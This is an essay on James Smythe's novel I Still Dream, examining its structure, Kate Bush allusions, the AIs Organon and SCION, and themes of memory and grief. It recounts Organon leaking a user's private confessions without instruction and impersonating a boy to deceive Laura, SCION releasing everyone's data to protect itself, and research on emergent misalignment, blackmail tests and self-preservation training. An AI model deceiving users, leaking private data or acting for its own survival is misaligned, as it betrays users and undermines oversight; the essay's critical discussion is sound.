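# James Smythe's novel I Still Dream and its homemade AI, Organon

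## The novel, its author and its order of telling

James Smythe's *I Still Dream* (2018) is a science fiction novel about Laura Bow, a British programmer, and Organon, the artificial intelligence she writes in her bedroom at 17 and keeps developing in private for the rest of her life. Organon begins as a kind of diary that responds with questions, and Laura hopes it might one day help people work out who they are. Bow, the software company of her missing father, Daniel, builds its own AI, SCION, and over the following decades puts it into almost every product people buy. SCION eventually causes a disaster by publishing the private data it holds. Laura has to decide whether the rest of the world should have Organon.

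HarperCollins published the book under its Borough Press imprint. The Borough Press' *I Still Dream* page dates the 400-page hardback to 5 April 2018. The book was timely. Less than three weeks earlier, newspapers had reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the Facebook data of millions of people for political campaigns, and Runalong The Shelves' *I Still Dream by James Smythe*, a review from that spring, begins with Facebook. Smythe cannot have been reacting to the scandal, because the copyright page dates the ebook edition to November 2017, and a reader with an advance copy reviewed it on Goodreads' *I Still Dream* page that same month.

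Smythe lives in London and teaches creative writing. *The Machine* (2013) is the closest of his earlier books to *I Still Dream*. In it, a woman uses an outlawed device to try to restore her husband's lost memories. It was a finalist for the 2014 Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for science fiction. GeekDad's *5 Reasons to Read ‘I Still Dream’ by James Smythe* (2018) pairs the two novels because both deal with memory and its loss, and Blair, a reader on Goodreads, noticed a tiny reference to *The Machine* in *I Still Dream*.

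He has since written for television, including episodes of *The Last Kingdom*, *Vigil* and *All Her Fault*. In April 2026 the BBC announced *Sutherland*, a six-part drama he created about Britain's first crewed space mission. In Screen Scotland's *BBC announces new sci-fi thriller Sutherland* he calls it "at heart a love story, a story of loss, a story of discovery", a description that also fits *I Still Dream*. World Productions' *Sutherland* page lists the series for 2027.

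### The eight chapters

Each chapter has a year and a phrase for its title. In printed order they are:

1. *1997: Okay, Computer.* Laura narrates six October days in west London, in the present tense. Her computer teacher, Mr Ryan, passes Organon off as his own work to some old employers, and by Saturday Laura has privately decided to take an internship in California with Mark Ocean, who runs Bow.
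2. *2007: A Very Modern Piracy.* Charlie, who works on SCION at Bow's Californian offices, narrates, starting from the night that he and Laura break up. A colleague, Johann Park, has just given SCION a voice and connected it to the network.
3. *2017: That Be-My-Baby Drumbeat.* Laura and her husband, Harris, visit his parents in Kuala Lumpur. Organon now runs on her phone. The narrator is probably Laura.
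4. *2027: Wave after Wave, Each Mightier than the Last.* Laura is about 47, and this is the first chapter that lay in the future when the book came out. The narrator is unconfirmed.
5. *2037: Every Time it Rains.* Laura, by now in her late fifties, finds a letter from her father on an old floppy disk. The narrator is unconfirmed.
6. *1987: I Won't Forget.* Daniel Bow narrates the one chapter out of sequence. He tells how he and Ocean set up the company, and the reader at last learns what became of him.
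7. *2047: Present Tense.* Laura is about 67. Her own memory fails late in the book, in this chapter or the next. The narrator is unconfirmed.
8. *2§§7: Of Organon.* Smythe blanks out the middle digits of the year. One reader on Goodreads takes it for 2067, and another calls it an undisclosed year in the far future. The narrator is unconfirmed.

Reviewers are vague about the second half, mostly to avoid spoiling it. Herbert (2018), in *Book Review*, describes Laura as a sought-after technology consultant who hides Organon from everyone, and Runalong The Shelves describes her public warnings about badly made AI. Both stages come after her time at Bow, and the data release comes later still, but neither reviewer dates any of these events. The date of the letter is also an inference. Mond (2018), in *Ian Mond Reviews I Still Dream by James Smythe*, puts Laura in her late fifties when she finds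 it, and she was 17 in 1997, so she would be 57 in 2037.

The case that Laura narrates the 2017 chapter rests on a phrase she uses habitually. Throughout the first chapter she writes "I don't say:" followed by the retort she held back. Charlie has noticed the habit too and thinks of it as her mantra. The book blog Blue Book Balloon quotes a line in the same form about a frightening car journey. The line mentions Nor and Zara, names that would suit Malaysia, so the narrator is probably Laura in Kuala Lumpur, though the blog does not give the chapter.

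The other evidence about who narrates the novel is indirect. Audible's *I Still Dream* page lists five readers for the audiobook, which suggests that the novel has several narrators but doesn't identify them. The Irish Times' *I Still Dream review* (2018) mentions, but doesn't name, a man who tells a love story from somewhere near death.

### What the gaps hide

The first chapter ends with Laura discovering that Organon wrote the latest emails supposedly from Shawn, an American boy she knows only online. She opens the program, its usual greeting comes up, and she has no idea how to begin to reply. The next page jumps ten years to 2007, where an angry man is telling himself that he hates Laura Bow. If Laura ever confronted Organon, she did so during the years the novel skips. The reader's only clue to what happened is that she still wishes Organon good morning when she gets to work.

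Smythe also leaves some connections for the reader to make. In 1997 Organon forwards Laura an email in which Mr Ryan offers the software to somebody called Mark. The accompanying CV lists Bow among Ryan's past employers. Someone on a forum traces the recipient's computer to a server farm in San Francisco. On the day Ryan's scheme collapses, Mark Ocean writes to Laura from California to offer her an internship, explaining that he has been reading her blog posts about AI. Laura never connects these facts on the page. A reader who does will suspect that Ocean had seen Organon before he wrote to her, and will start the 2007 section trusting Bow much less than Laura seemed to at 17.

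Sometimes the reader knows more than the narrator. In 2007 Charlie sees Laura's hand go to her arm during a quarrel in the office, and congratulates himself on knowing all her tells. The reader knows from the first chapter that the teenage Laura used to burn her elbow with matches when she was unhappy. Charlie may or may not know this, and in the opening scenes he only notes the gesture. He also narrates in the past tense and mentions what he would think years later, so he is remembering Laura, whereas she described events as they happened.

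Blue Book Balloon notes that Smythe plants details that make proper sense only when someone remembers them in a later decade. The reader then pieces together an understanding from two points of view, much as memory works in the novel. GeekDad makes the simpler point that the ten-year steps show how much of an adult's behaviour goes back to childhood. The two readings are compatible. At 57, Laura is still shaped by her father's absence, and the reader can see this because Smythe leaves out most of the years in which she might have persuaded herself to move on.

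The order of telling matters most for the 1987 chapter. It is the earliest by date, but Smythe places it sixth, which preserves the mystery about Laura's father. For some forty years of story, the reader has little more to go on than Laura does: a photograph, taken the day before he left, of the two of them at a keyboard, a few anecdotes, and her mother's word that he was a good guy who changed in his last weeks at home. Then Laura finds the letter, and her father's chapter follows directly. The chapter may well be the letter. One Goodreads reader complains of an explanation of AI in epistolary form, "from the grave", which would fit. Either way, the reader finds out at about the same moment as Laura. The long wait raises expectations for the explanation, and Blue Book Balloon had imagined something more dramatic.

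### "Cloudbusting" and the name Organon

The book's title and the AI's name both come from Kate Bush's song "Cloudbusting", on her 1985 album *Hounds of Love*. On the Monday of the first chapter, Laura is making a mixtape for Shawn and reaches for a cassette that her father recorded for her from his vinyl. Her favourite song on it opens, as she quotes it, "I still dream of Organon". As a child she gave the name to an imaginary friend. When she had to name her program, she used it again, intending to change it later, but she never did.

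Bush sings "Orgonon", not "Organon". Orgonon was the Maine estate of Wilhelm Reich, an Austrian psychoanalyst who believed he had discovered a life energy, orgone. He built a "cloudbuster", a bank of pipes that he pointed at the sky to make rain. Reich's son Peter was a boy when the American authorities sent his father to prison, where Reich died in 1957. Bush based the song on Peter's memoir, *A Book of Dreams*, and sings it from the boy's point of view.

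The song is about an inventor whose child loses him and goes on dreaming about him, which fits Laura almost too well. She sings along to every word of the album but admits that she has no idea what any of the songs are about. The Nerd Daily's *I Still Dream by James Smythe* points out the father and child in the song. Wallace (2019), in *Review of ‘I Still Dream’ by James Smythe*, thinks that Smythe counts on his readers to know the album already, and that the sad scenes affect them more if they do.

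Laura does not remark on the spelling in 1997, and Mond quotes the novel's version of the lyric as though it were Bush's. The change could be a child's mishearing, since Laura knew the song from a home recording and first gave the name to someone imaginary. It could also be a small joke of Smythe's. *Organon* is Greek for a tool or instrument and the traditional title of Aristotle's writings on logic, so it suits a piece of software better than the name of Reich's estate does.

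Several chapter titles also come from Bush. "Every Time it Rains" and "I Won't Forget" are both phrases from "Cloudbusting". In the song the child says "I won't forget" to "Daddy", and Smythe uses it as the title of the father's chapter. "Wave after Wave, Each Mightier than the Last" comes from Tennyson's *Idylls of the King* by way of Bush, who printed the passage on the sleeve of *Hounds of Love*. The last chapter's title, "Of Organon", finishes the line that the book's title begins. The Irish Times raises the possibility that the "I" who still dreams is Organon rather than Laura, and the placing of "Of Organon" fits that reading.

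Other titles refer to other records. "That Be-My-Baby Drumbeat" refers to the opening of the Ronettes' 1963 single, and "Okay, Computer" is the title of Radiohead's 1997 album with the first word spelled out. "Present Tense" is also the title of a 2016 Radiohead song. The match is probably deliberate, since Laura claims to have put the band on every tape she ever made.

### The epigraphs

Smythe prints two quotations before the first chapter. The longer one consists of seven questions from a human being and seven answers from a machine. The machine says the purpose of life is "To serve the greater good" and the purpose of living is "To live for ever." It has no answer when asked the purpose of emotions, and its example of something immoral is "The fact that you have a child."

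Smythe credits this to a 2015 conversation with "Google's DEEPMIND AI", which is slightly wrong. The exchange comes from *A Neural Conversational Model*, a 2015 paper by Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who were then working at Google itself and not at DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought the year before. Their system was a neural network that built each reply a word at a time, choosing words likely to follow what had come before. Nobody had taught it a view about children or the greater good. For general conversation of this sort, Vinyals and Le had trained it on film subtitles, so its answers are more or less film dialogue.

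The epigraph is an odd companion for Organon. In it, a person asks the large questions and a program answers them with great confidence, whereas the program Laura has built in her bedroom asks the questions and she has to find the answers.

The second epigraph, "I want full manual control now," comes from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. There the line is an order to a spaceship and begins with "Okay, computer", which Smythe leaves out. Radiohead took their album title from the line, and the missing words appear a page or two later in *I Still Dream*, at the head of the 1997 section.

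## How Organon and SCION are made, and why only one can be trusted

Laura writes Organon's questions herself. In the 1997 chapter she types them into the program one by one, along with rules for when it may ask them and when it may interrupt. Organon opens on an off-white screen, a colour she chose because it is calming, and a text box asks what she would like to talk about. Every night for six months she has answered by describing her day and how she felt about it. Organon stores her answers and asks her about them. On the Monday, after she has written about Shawn, the phone bill and her parents, it asks how getting an email from Shawn makes her feel, whether her mother is only trying to help, and why she hurts herself.

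Organon's next question depends on what Laura writes. If she has a lot to say, it asks more probing questions. If she repeats certain key phrases, it treats them as important and keeps steering her towards them. It never tells her that she is right or wrong. Laura explains that she modelled Organon on a therapist she saw at seven, after her father disappeared, who gave her hot chocolate and asked how things made her feel. The therapist sometimes forgot what Laura had told her, and Laura thinks computers are better than people in this respect because they need never forget.

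Programs of this kind are much older than Organon. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Organon also has a permanent memory, so it could reveal far more than ELIZA about the people who talk to it.

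Mr Ryan tells Laura that Organon isn't really AI. He says an AI can play chess, or it'll launch nukes or something. Laura answers that Organon understands which questions to ask, when to ask them and when it has gone too far. She adds that every piece of software is AI, which doesn't help her case, because then we would learn nothing about Organon by calling it AI. Her first argument is better, though following a rule about when to interrupt is much less than understanding. Ryan seems to have the stronger case on the Tuesday, when Laura confirms that she is still typing in the words, but by Thursday Organon is asking questions that she never typed.

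### Mr Ryan's copy

On the Tuesday, Ryan asks to take Organon home and test it, hinting that this would help him recommend Laura for university. She gives in but asks for ten minutes with the program first. She hides a function in his copy that will email her a report after each session, and prevents the copy from running without an internet connection. Everything she has told Organon stays on the computer in her bedroom.

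The first report shows that Ryan used the program for four hours. It lists Organon's questions by number but leaves out his answers, because Laura intended what people tell Organon to be theirs alone. On Wednesday she correctly guesses that he has told some companies about it. She deletes the copy on the school computer and demands the disk, which he says is at home. That evening he talks to Organon for another five hours.

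On Thursday Ryan is missing from school, and one of the day's reports comes from a computer that Laura doesn't recognise. Organon asks how she would fix the problem. She types that she would get his address, go and talk to him, and take her work back. Then a report arrives in which Ryan has told Organon that he is a failure, and that he gave the software to former colleagues and claimed it as his own. Two more emails follow, apparently from his hard drive. One is his letter to the buyer, and the other is an order to an internet provider that includes his home address. Laura asks Organon whether it did this, and it replies that it isn't sure it understands the question.

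She goes to the house on Friday and finds Ryan close to tears. The buyers have received his confessions and private emails, and they rang that morning to call him a liar and a thief. Mond summarises the episode as Organon acting for Laura, without instruction, by emailing the vendor proof that Ryan didn't own the software. That is accurate, but it sounds tidier than the scene itself, where the proof is hours of private writing by a lonely man who thought he was talking to something like a therapist.

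Smythe never explains how Organon did this. Laura typed her wish into the copy in her bedroom and the copy in Ryan's kitchen acted on it, so the two had presumably been in contact. Someone on a programming forum has already told her that software able to send bug reports can probably receive information too. If the copies communicated that way, Laura built the channel herself and Organon used it for another purpose. She admits she never planned for what would happen once the program existed.

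Laura decides that Organon helped her because she asked it to. She is partly right, since she wanted her work back and needed an address, and the address arrived. But she never asked it to write to the buyers, and she could have recovered the disk without their seeing any of Ryan's confessions. Standing in his kitchen, she worries about what he might do to himself. Ryan was a user too, and Organon searched his computer and used what he had told it against him. In the same week, it was apparently willing to deceive Laura as well, writing to her as Shawn because she had told it that his replies made her feel better.

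The act is loyal, but it is also a warning to anyone who isn't Laura. Ryan's downfall is easy to enjoy because he is a thief, and a reader on NetGalley's *I Still Dream* page loves the scenes in which Organon makes its own decisions and shows "its own kind of moral compass". Still, Organon has released someone's private data without authorisation to protect something, and SCION will later do the same to the whole world.

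### An assistant for one person

Ten years later Organon runs on Laura's computer at Bow, where she works alongside the SCION team. She leaves because she disagrees with the company about how to teach an AI. She then works freelance and, according to Herbert, won't use any product connected with Bow.

Organon grows from a diary into an assistant. LoveReading's *I Still Dream by James Smythe* compares it to a skilled human assistant who tells Laura what she needs to know, filters out the rest and anticipates what she will want. It picks her music and stops her from sending messages when she is drunk. Stopping a message is more delicate than picking music, because Organon has to overrule what Laura wants at the time for the sake of what she will want the next morning. It made a similar judgement about Shawn in 1997, but by now she presumably knows what it is doing.

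One reader on NetGalley asks whether a computer that learns to filter information is also learning to shape it. That is a risk for Laura, who sees the world partly through what Organon selects and would find it hard to notice what it left out.

### SCION

By the time SCION produces its first words in 2007, Charlie and Johann Park have worked on it for four years, starting from a tangle of old code left by programmers who had long since gone. Charlie calls it their adopted baby, and an orphan. A scion is a descendant or an heir, so the name is slightly cruel when Daniel Bow's actual daughter, Laura, sits in the same room. Some of the old code may be Daniel's, since a reader on NetGalley describes Laura's program as going head to head with her father's. Organon also comes from him, in a way. Laura learned to program from the books he left behind, and reading them, with his notes in the margins,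 gave her the idea for it. The two programs seem to be family, and The Irish Times calls SCION the "sociopathic Cain to Organon's Abel".

According to Wallace, Bow's programmers also rip off Laura's creation directly to make their own AI more effective, while assuring everybody that they aren't building Skynet, the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. If Ocean was Ryan's buyer, they have been able to do this since 1997.

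Their carelessness is plain from the first scene in the lab. When Park asks SCION what its function is, it says that it exists to learn. Charlie then asks it who Johann Park is, and it describes a designer from Palo Alto. At lunch Charlie remembers that Park isn't from Palo Alto. The company's records wouldn't say that he is, but Park's own website would, because he lies about it there, so SCION must have been on the internet. Park insists that he built a wall around it. Charlie can hear that Park has no idea what he has done, and runs back to the lab to pull out the cables.

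Bow teaches SCION by having it play games, first Pong and then Space Invaders. This resembles real AI research, which Smythe may have known about. In a well-known 2013 paper, the AI company DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven games, including these two, from the screen and the score. The Nerd Daily points out that a player wins at Space Invaders by destroying every ship on the screen, but in the arcade original another wave always follows, which makes the lesson bleaker. The player can't negotiate or stop shooting, and the game ends when the player's own ships are gone. A program that learned about life from this game would learn to attack and to protect itself.

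Laura objects by asking what a child learns about life if you teach it to fight and retaliate, as Yzabel paraphrases her in *I Still Dream by James Smythe* (2018). According to Mond, she thinks of SCION as an unruly teenager that "pulls the wings off flies" and believes it will inevitably put its own interests ahead of humanity's.

Bow sells SCION despite her warnings. It comes to run people's devices and store their information, public and private. Eventually it sees humans as a threat and protects itself by releasing the private data on its servers. The release destabilises governments and, because everybody's secrets are now public, damages trust between ordinary people. It isn't obvious how this keeps SCION safe, but perhaps people who are busy with one another's secrets are in no position to switch it off. The programmers had joked about Skynet for years, but The Nerd Daily notes that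 none of them had seen this coming.

### What Laura thinks AI is for

To do any of this, SCION needs only a habit of defending itself and access to everyone's files, not consciousness. Laura has argued for most of her life that the industry worries about the wrong thing. In Mond's account, she thinks it is a mistake to try to copy human mental states or create digital sentience, and that programmers should instead build a tool that understands human psychology well enough to tell people something about themselves. She tells a room of sceptical engineers that people can't do this alone because "we're too close to us. But maybe a computer isn't."

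Laura had roughly the same hope for Organon at 17. The argument is appealing but incomplete, because Organon learned about people from her and at first asked her only questions she had written, so it hardly gave her an outside view. She had noticed something similar in therapy, where after a while she was really helping herself. A practical problem is that a tool like this improves as it learns more about its user, which also makes any leak worse.

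The pronouns other characters use show how they see the programs. Ryan calls Organon "her" from the start. Laura says "it", although the imaginary friend she named it after was a "him", and she finds Ryan's "her" icky when he asks to take the program home and let her stretch her legs. After Organon ruins him, Ryan never wants to see "it" again, and Laura notices the change at once. In 2007, when Park asks Charlie, "You booted her yet?", he means SCION, but Charlie, fresh from the break-up, thinks he means Laura. Shortly before this, Charlie wonders when he will move past "it", then corrects "it" to "her".

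Ryan and Park both call the software they are handling "her", and both hope to impress people with it. Laura takes Organon more seriously than either of them takes anything, without needing it to be a woman or a person. Later in the book, as the programs become more capable and more familiar, the characters still switch between "he", "she" and "it" for both AIs.

### Which difference matters

An AI is trustworthy if its user can rely on it to act in her interest and keep what she tells it private. Laura can trust Organon in this sense, at least once she is an adult, but nobody can trust SCION. It is hard to draw a lesson from this because the two differ in so many ways.

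| | Organon | SCION |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Laura's accounts of her own life | Games that it has to win |
| Owner | Laura | Bow, under Mark Ocean |
| Users | Laura and, for a few days, Mr Ryan | Almost everybody |
| Secrecy | Laura hides it for decades | Bow sells it openly |
| Purpose | To help its user understand herself | To win, and then to run Bow's products |

Laura blames the training, and recent research gives her some support. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained language models on one narrow task, writing code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained this way tend to seek control and violate privacy, which is close to a description of SCION. The wider misbehaviour largely went away when the same faulty code was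 presented as material for a security course, so the apparent purpose of the task matters too. Good behaviour can also spread. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested the AI company Anthropic's models on fictional dilemmas in which they could, for example, blackmail someone. Training on examples of an AI behaving properly in similar dilemmas cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but including more of the ethical reasoning in the examples cut it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user about the user's own dilemma worked at least as well with far less text. Those conversations are the closest parallel in this research to Organon's nights with Laura.

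The models differ from SCION in what they know beforehand. A language model has read a vast amount of human writing before anyone gives it bad code, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the wider misbehaviour to a persona, roughly a character the model can play, that was already there. A program that had only played Space Invaders would have no such character to bring out, and would probably just become good at the game. The effect is also less consistent than SCION's story suggests. Betley's models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Teaching self-protection directly looks like a more reliable way to produce a SCION. In *Shared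 SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a model trained to argue for its own survival also did so in new situations, most of all when its training had explained why. Even so, in a conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued for its survival without refusing or deceiving anyone.

Training can't explain everything in the novel either. Nobody taught Organon to fight, yet within a week of meeting its second user it had exposed his secrets and impersonated a boy in America. And if Bow copied Laura's work into SCION, the code can't be what makes Organon safe, because SCION still couldn't be trusted.

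The number of users explains more. Organon serves only Laura, so it never has to choose between people. SCION holds the secrets of millions of people who want different things, and its owner, Bow, wants something else again. Ownership matters here mainly because it decides the scale. Bow makes money by putting SCION into everything, whereas Laura has no reason to distribute Organon. Her secrecy limits the harm Organon could do and keeps thieves away. It also means that only Laura can check what the program is doing, and in 1997 she found out about Ryan and Shawn only afterwards.

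The Nerd Daily would add that people should be able to opt in to technology like this. Laura did, but SCION's users had little choice once it was in nearly every product. Ryan chose Organon without knowing that it was reporting to Laura.

Laura considers giving Organon to the world, which would remove two of its protections, the single user and the secrecy, and leave her relying on its training and purpose alone. Smythe is hopeful about this. A reader on NetGalley describes the later Organon as benefiting people's lives in general, not only Laura's. But the one time in 1997 that Organon had two users with opposing interests, it sided with the user who had written it.

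## Memory, dementia and grief

On the first night of the novel, Laura decides that the beauty of a computer is that "it'll remember something for ever, if you want it to." She is thinking of a therapist who sometimes needed telling twice, and whose name Laura has herself forgotten, though she can still smell the hot chocolate and taste the biscuits. What happens the next afternoon suggests that a computer can remember for ever only if somebody looks after it. Laura opens up her mother's computer, which used to be her father's, and disturbs a mouse that has probably been chewing the cables. The machine catches fire while she is in the shower. She unscrews the hard drive from the hot case to save her mother's spreadsheets, not knowing whether any other computer will be able to read them.

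Laura looks after Organon for the rest of her life. It gains abilities as the people around her lose theirs, and eventually she starts to lose her own.

### The cat and the father-in-law

The first character to lose his memory is the family cat, Stub, who is 17, the same age as Laura. He wobbles, falls off things and has recently urinated on the kettle. When a mouse shoots out of the computer, he hurries in with his fur on end and then loses interest, as if he had forgotten what to do next. Laura's stepfather, Paul, has begun to get a certain look when he strokes Stub, and nobody in the house will talk about what it means. The Irish Times calls the condition feline dementia. Laura says Stub "almost forgot how to be the cat he was before", which makes being oneself sound like a skill. In the same week, Organon starts asking questions that nobody has typed into it.

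Twenty years later, in Kuala Lumpur, Laura's father-in-law is losing his memory. He is almost certainly the Mr Tan whose decline The Irish Times compares with Stub's. Blue Book Balloon describes a scene in which a husband and wife make breakfast. He keeps making small mistakes, and she corrects each one so smoothly that they seem almost to be dancing, apparently without either of them thinking about it. The blog doesn't name the couple, but they are probably Harris's parents, since the husband is the one making mistakes.

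Blue Book Balloon compares these unthinking movements to the remarks of the two AIs, which can be surprisingly acute although they apparently have no consciousness behind them. Organon's work as Laura's assistant is a closer comparison, since Mrs Tan does the same work for her husband, with a frying pan in the way. The drawback of such good help is that a visitor at the table could easily think Mr Tan was managing, and he might think so too.

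It stops working when the family goes out. At one awful moment on the trip, Mr Tan makes what Smythe calls "the sound of a man realising there's a gap in what he knows". Stub was spared this, since he presumably never noticed that anything was missing. The trip may also be the car journey on which Laura silently wonders what will happen to Nor and Zara if the driver crashes. If Mr Tan is driving, she has seen the danger and kept quiet, much as her family did about the cat.

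On a first reading, Stub seems a sad and slightly comic old pet. When Laura is ill decades later, he looks like the first case in a series. Smythe dedicates the novel to his father and to the memory of his father-in-law, and he has Laura lose both a father and a father-in-law.

### Copies of copies

Laura knows a lot about copying from making mixtapes. Songs lose quality each time she copies them, so she keeps the original of a tape she makes for her friend Nadine and gives her the copy. For Shawn's tape she insists on a blank cassette, because on a used one you can sometimes hear the old recording underneath the new one, which she calls ghosting. Her favourite tape, the Kate Bush album, is itself a copy of her father's record, with the record's crackle and a tiny skip. Listening to it is one of her main ways of remembering him, but each play wears the tape out a little more, and years of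 playing have already warped it.

Human memory works in a somewhat similar way, because people rebuild a memory when they recall it instead of playing it back. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the classic case for this in 1932. He had people retell an unfamiliar Native American story several times. They dropped the parts that puzzled them and changed others until the story made sense.

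Laura half knows that she does this. In her stories about her father, he dropped her into a urinal at London Zoo, nearly died of a bee sting and fell drunk into a harbour. But she suspects that she remembers the stories behind the photographs rather than the man. When her mother cries on the Friday, Laura thinks she last saw her cry in the months after her father left, then wonders whether she made that up from some sad-looking pictures.

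Charlie's memory is less innocent, because he remembers things to fit the kind of person he has decided he is. In 2007 he tells himself that he and Laura both said cruel things on the night they broke up, then admits a moment later that only he did. His colleague Park remembers Charlie once buying him a birthday drink, but Charlie is sure it was somebody else because it doesn't sound like something he would do.

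A machine can store a record perfectly, but the record may already be inaccurate. According to The Nerd Daily, technology like Organon could give people nearly flawless recreations of the past, "memories that are incorruptible". GeekDad is more uneasy, arguing that people lose the chance to edit themselves when everything is captured as it happens. Organon will keep Laura's diary exactly as she typed it, but she typed it at night, when she had already begun to turn the day into a story. SCION also has a perfect memory, and it repeats Park's lie about coming from Palo Alto word for word.

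### Daniel Bow's disappearance

Daniel Bow left home in October 1987, when Laura was seven. The day before, he sat her on his lap at the computer and showed her how to program a flag. He told her empty spaces are just waiting for something to fill them. Then he held a camera at arm's length and took the last photograph she has of him. Her hands are on the keyboard, and the flag on the screen looks like a bruised Union Jack, all purples and greens. Laura first says he looks sad and she looks oblivious, then says they are both smiling. People tell her she has his eyes, and she worries about what that means for her.

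Laura's father took nothing with him when he left. Laura inherited his tapes and programming books, and her mother went on working at his computer with a word processor he had written for her. A friend of her mother's called him "a tremendous let-down", and the family never mourned him because, as Laura says, he hadn't died but "just went". Nadine lost her father too, but she was there when he was killed in a car crash, and Laura thinks this at least gave her an ending. The tenth anniversary of his leaving falls on the Monday of the first chapter, and Laura and her mother both forget it. Her mother notices only because she looks at a calendar while sorting out the phone bill. On Thursday Laura finds her sitting in Laura's bedroom, and they admit to each other that they miss him.

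The American family therapist Pauline Boss calls this kind of grief ambiguous loss. She uses the term for the families of missing people, who cannot tell whether to mourn, and for the families of people with dementia, who are losing someone who is still alive. Laura goes through both. Her mother connects the two in 1997, saying that the change in Daniel during his last few weeks at home was a bit like what has happened to Stub.

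Daniel probably didn't have dementia, though that comparison could lead a reader to suspect it. Peter Boyle, a reader on Goodreads, counts two characters who develop it, and Mr Tan and Laura account for both. Wallace mentions mental illness as another theme of the novel but doesn't say whose. Laura's mother may only have meant that she watched somebody she knew become somebody else.

Daniel also had trouble at work. Another reader on Goodreads writes that he sold the company before he vanished, and Laura's mother remembers that he hated Mark Ocean and warned her not to trust him. In 1997, Ocean tells Laura that he feels he owes it to her father to pay for her education. That could be guilt or an easy way to recruit her.

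Laura finds the answer in her late fifties, in a letter that Daniel left on a floppy disk. Mond says it explains where he is and why he had to leave. "Had to" suggests that Daniel thought he had no choice, but reviewers don't reveal his actual reason. He is probably dead by then, since one reader on Goodreads refers to Laura's "late father". Another reader there says that Laura finds her father's old computer but can't guess the password until some chapters later, when she tries her own name. The machine burned out in 1997, so she may be getting into the drive she rescued that afternoon.

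A floppy disk is a poor way to keep a message for several decades, because the magnetic coating deteriorates and the drives that can read it disappear. Daniel's letter reaches Laura because she, or someone close to her, kept the disk and still had a way to open it. The computer had stored the information for most of her life, but nobody had known what to ask it.

### Her mother's voice

After her mother's death, Organon speaks to Laura in a simulation of her mother's voice. Laura has already been imagining her mother's side of conversations since she was a teenager. In 1997, when she secretly reconnects the modem, she imagines her mother saying "You promised us" and knows which reply she will hold back. Organon has also sided with her mother before, as one of its earliest questions is whether her mother is only trying to help.

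Organon's imitation of Shawn is the best guide to whether the voice is a comfort or a mistake. Organon understood that Laura was lonely but misjudged what would help. The fake emails kept her company for a few days, but they also kept her writing to a boy who wanted her to stop, and he eventually told her so in the cruellest terms he could think of.

Organon's imitation of Laura's mother is less risky, because Laura knows her mother is dead and no one will write back to object. The comfort may well be real, but Organon is again responding to a person's absence by supplying an imitation, so it is fair to read the scene as both comfort and error. Runalong The Shelves is more hopeful and sees a possible benefit in technology that lets people speak to their pasts. By The Nerd Daily's standard of opting in, whether Laura asked for the imitation matters more than how good it is.

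Chatbots that imitate the dead now exist. For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten people who had used chatbots while grieving. Some had set up the chatbot to play the person they had lost, and several found that it let them say things they hadn't managed to say before the person died. The study shows that this can help some people, but it was small and its participants had chosen to use a chatbot, so it can't show how one would affect everybody else. In *Generative Ghosts* (2025), Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker distinguish between a program that talks about the dead person and one that talks as the dead person. They think the second kind is more likely to make the death harder to accept. They also warn that users could suffer a second bereavement if the service shuts down. Laura has less reason to fear this because she owns her software.

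People might also confuse the imitation with their memories of the person. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested a similar effect with pictures in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025). They showed photographs to 200 people and later showed them either the same photographs or versions that AI had edited, animated or both. People who saw animated versions of edited photographs reported about twice as many false memories of the originals as people who saw the originals again, and were more confident in those false memories. The experiment didn't involve voices or grief. Still, someone who listened to a simulated parent for long enough might have trouble remembering whether the parent or the simulation had said something, a confusion Laura would recognise as ghosting.

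### Organon and Laura at the end

Laura develops dementia in old age. She built Organon partly to keep a record of her life, and it now knows that life better than she does. Wallace says that Organon finds a "solution" but describes it only as "pure SF of the most emotional kind". A Goodreads reader gives the clearest hint about what it does, under a spoiler warning. This reader lost a close friend while reading the last two chapters and would like to think that she lives on somewhere "in some form of technology". Another Goodreads reader describes the novel as travelling through Laura's life "and beyond". Organon therefore seems to preserve Laura in some form, though whether it transfers her mind, simulates her or simply remembers her is open to interpretation.

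A simulation would be the natural next step after her mother's voice, and Organon would have far more to work with, since it has Laura's own account of her life since she was 17. Dementia usually erases recent memories first and the oldest last, so Organon's record would complement the memories Laura still had. The memories she kept might be those from before Organon existed, such as her father loading a game from a cassette.

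Her diary would still give only her side. Runalong The Shelves argues that you need everyone's view of someone to truly know them, and that Smythe uses this idea in both his choice of narrators and Organon's development. This suggests a bolder reading, in which Organon has gathered the chapters narrated by other people and the whole novel is its reconstruction of Laura. Charlie, at least, blogs about the break-up, so Organon could have found some of his side online. But many novels have several narrators, so their presence here is weak evidence for this reading, and no reviewer proposes it.

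The last chapter's speaker is also unclear. The Irish Times describes a love story told by an "unexpected Romeo" close to death, who remembers or imagines his Juliet as eternally alive. Laura's husband would hardly be unexpected. Charlie is possible, since in the 2007 section he is already looking back on Laura from years later. The chapter's title, "Of Organon", suggests the AI, which some characters call "he". One reader on Goodreads recalls Organon saying that it is alive and that its nature is to make sure it doesn't die, which suggests that it could die.

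The year in the chapter's heading, 2§§7, may be another clue. It looks like text from a damaged file. If Organon is the narrator, it has lost the date, so there is a gap in what it knows too.

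## How reviewers judged the book

Most reviewers liked *I Still Dream*. Three days after publication, Runalong The Shelves called it one of the novels of the year. The least enthusiastic were Houman Barekat, whose *Guardian* review was mixed, and the blogger Yzabel, who gave it three stars. Many of the bloggers, including Yzabel, had free advance copies, which is normal and evidently didn't guarantee enthusiasm. GeekDad's reviewer already counted Smythe as a favourite author.

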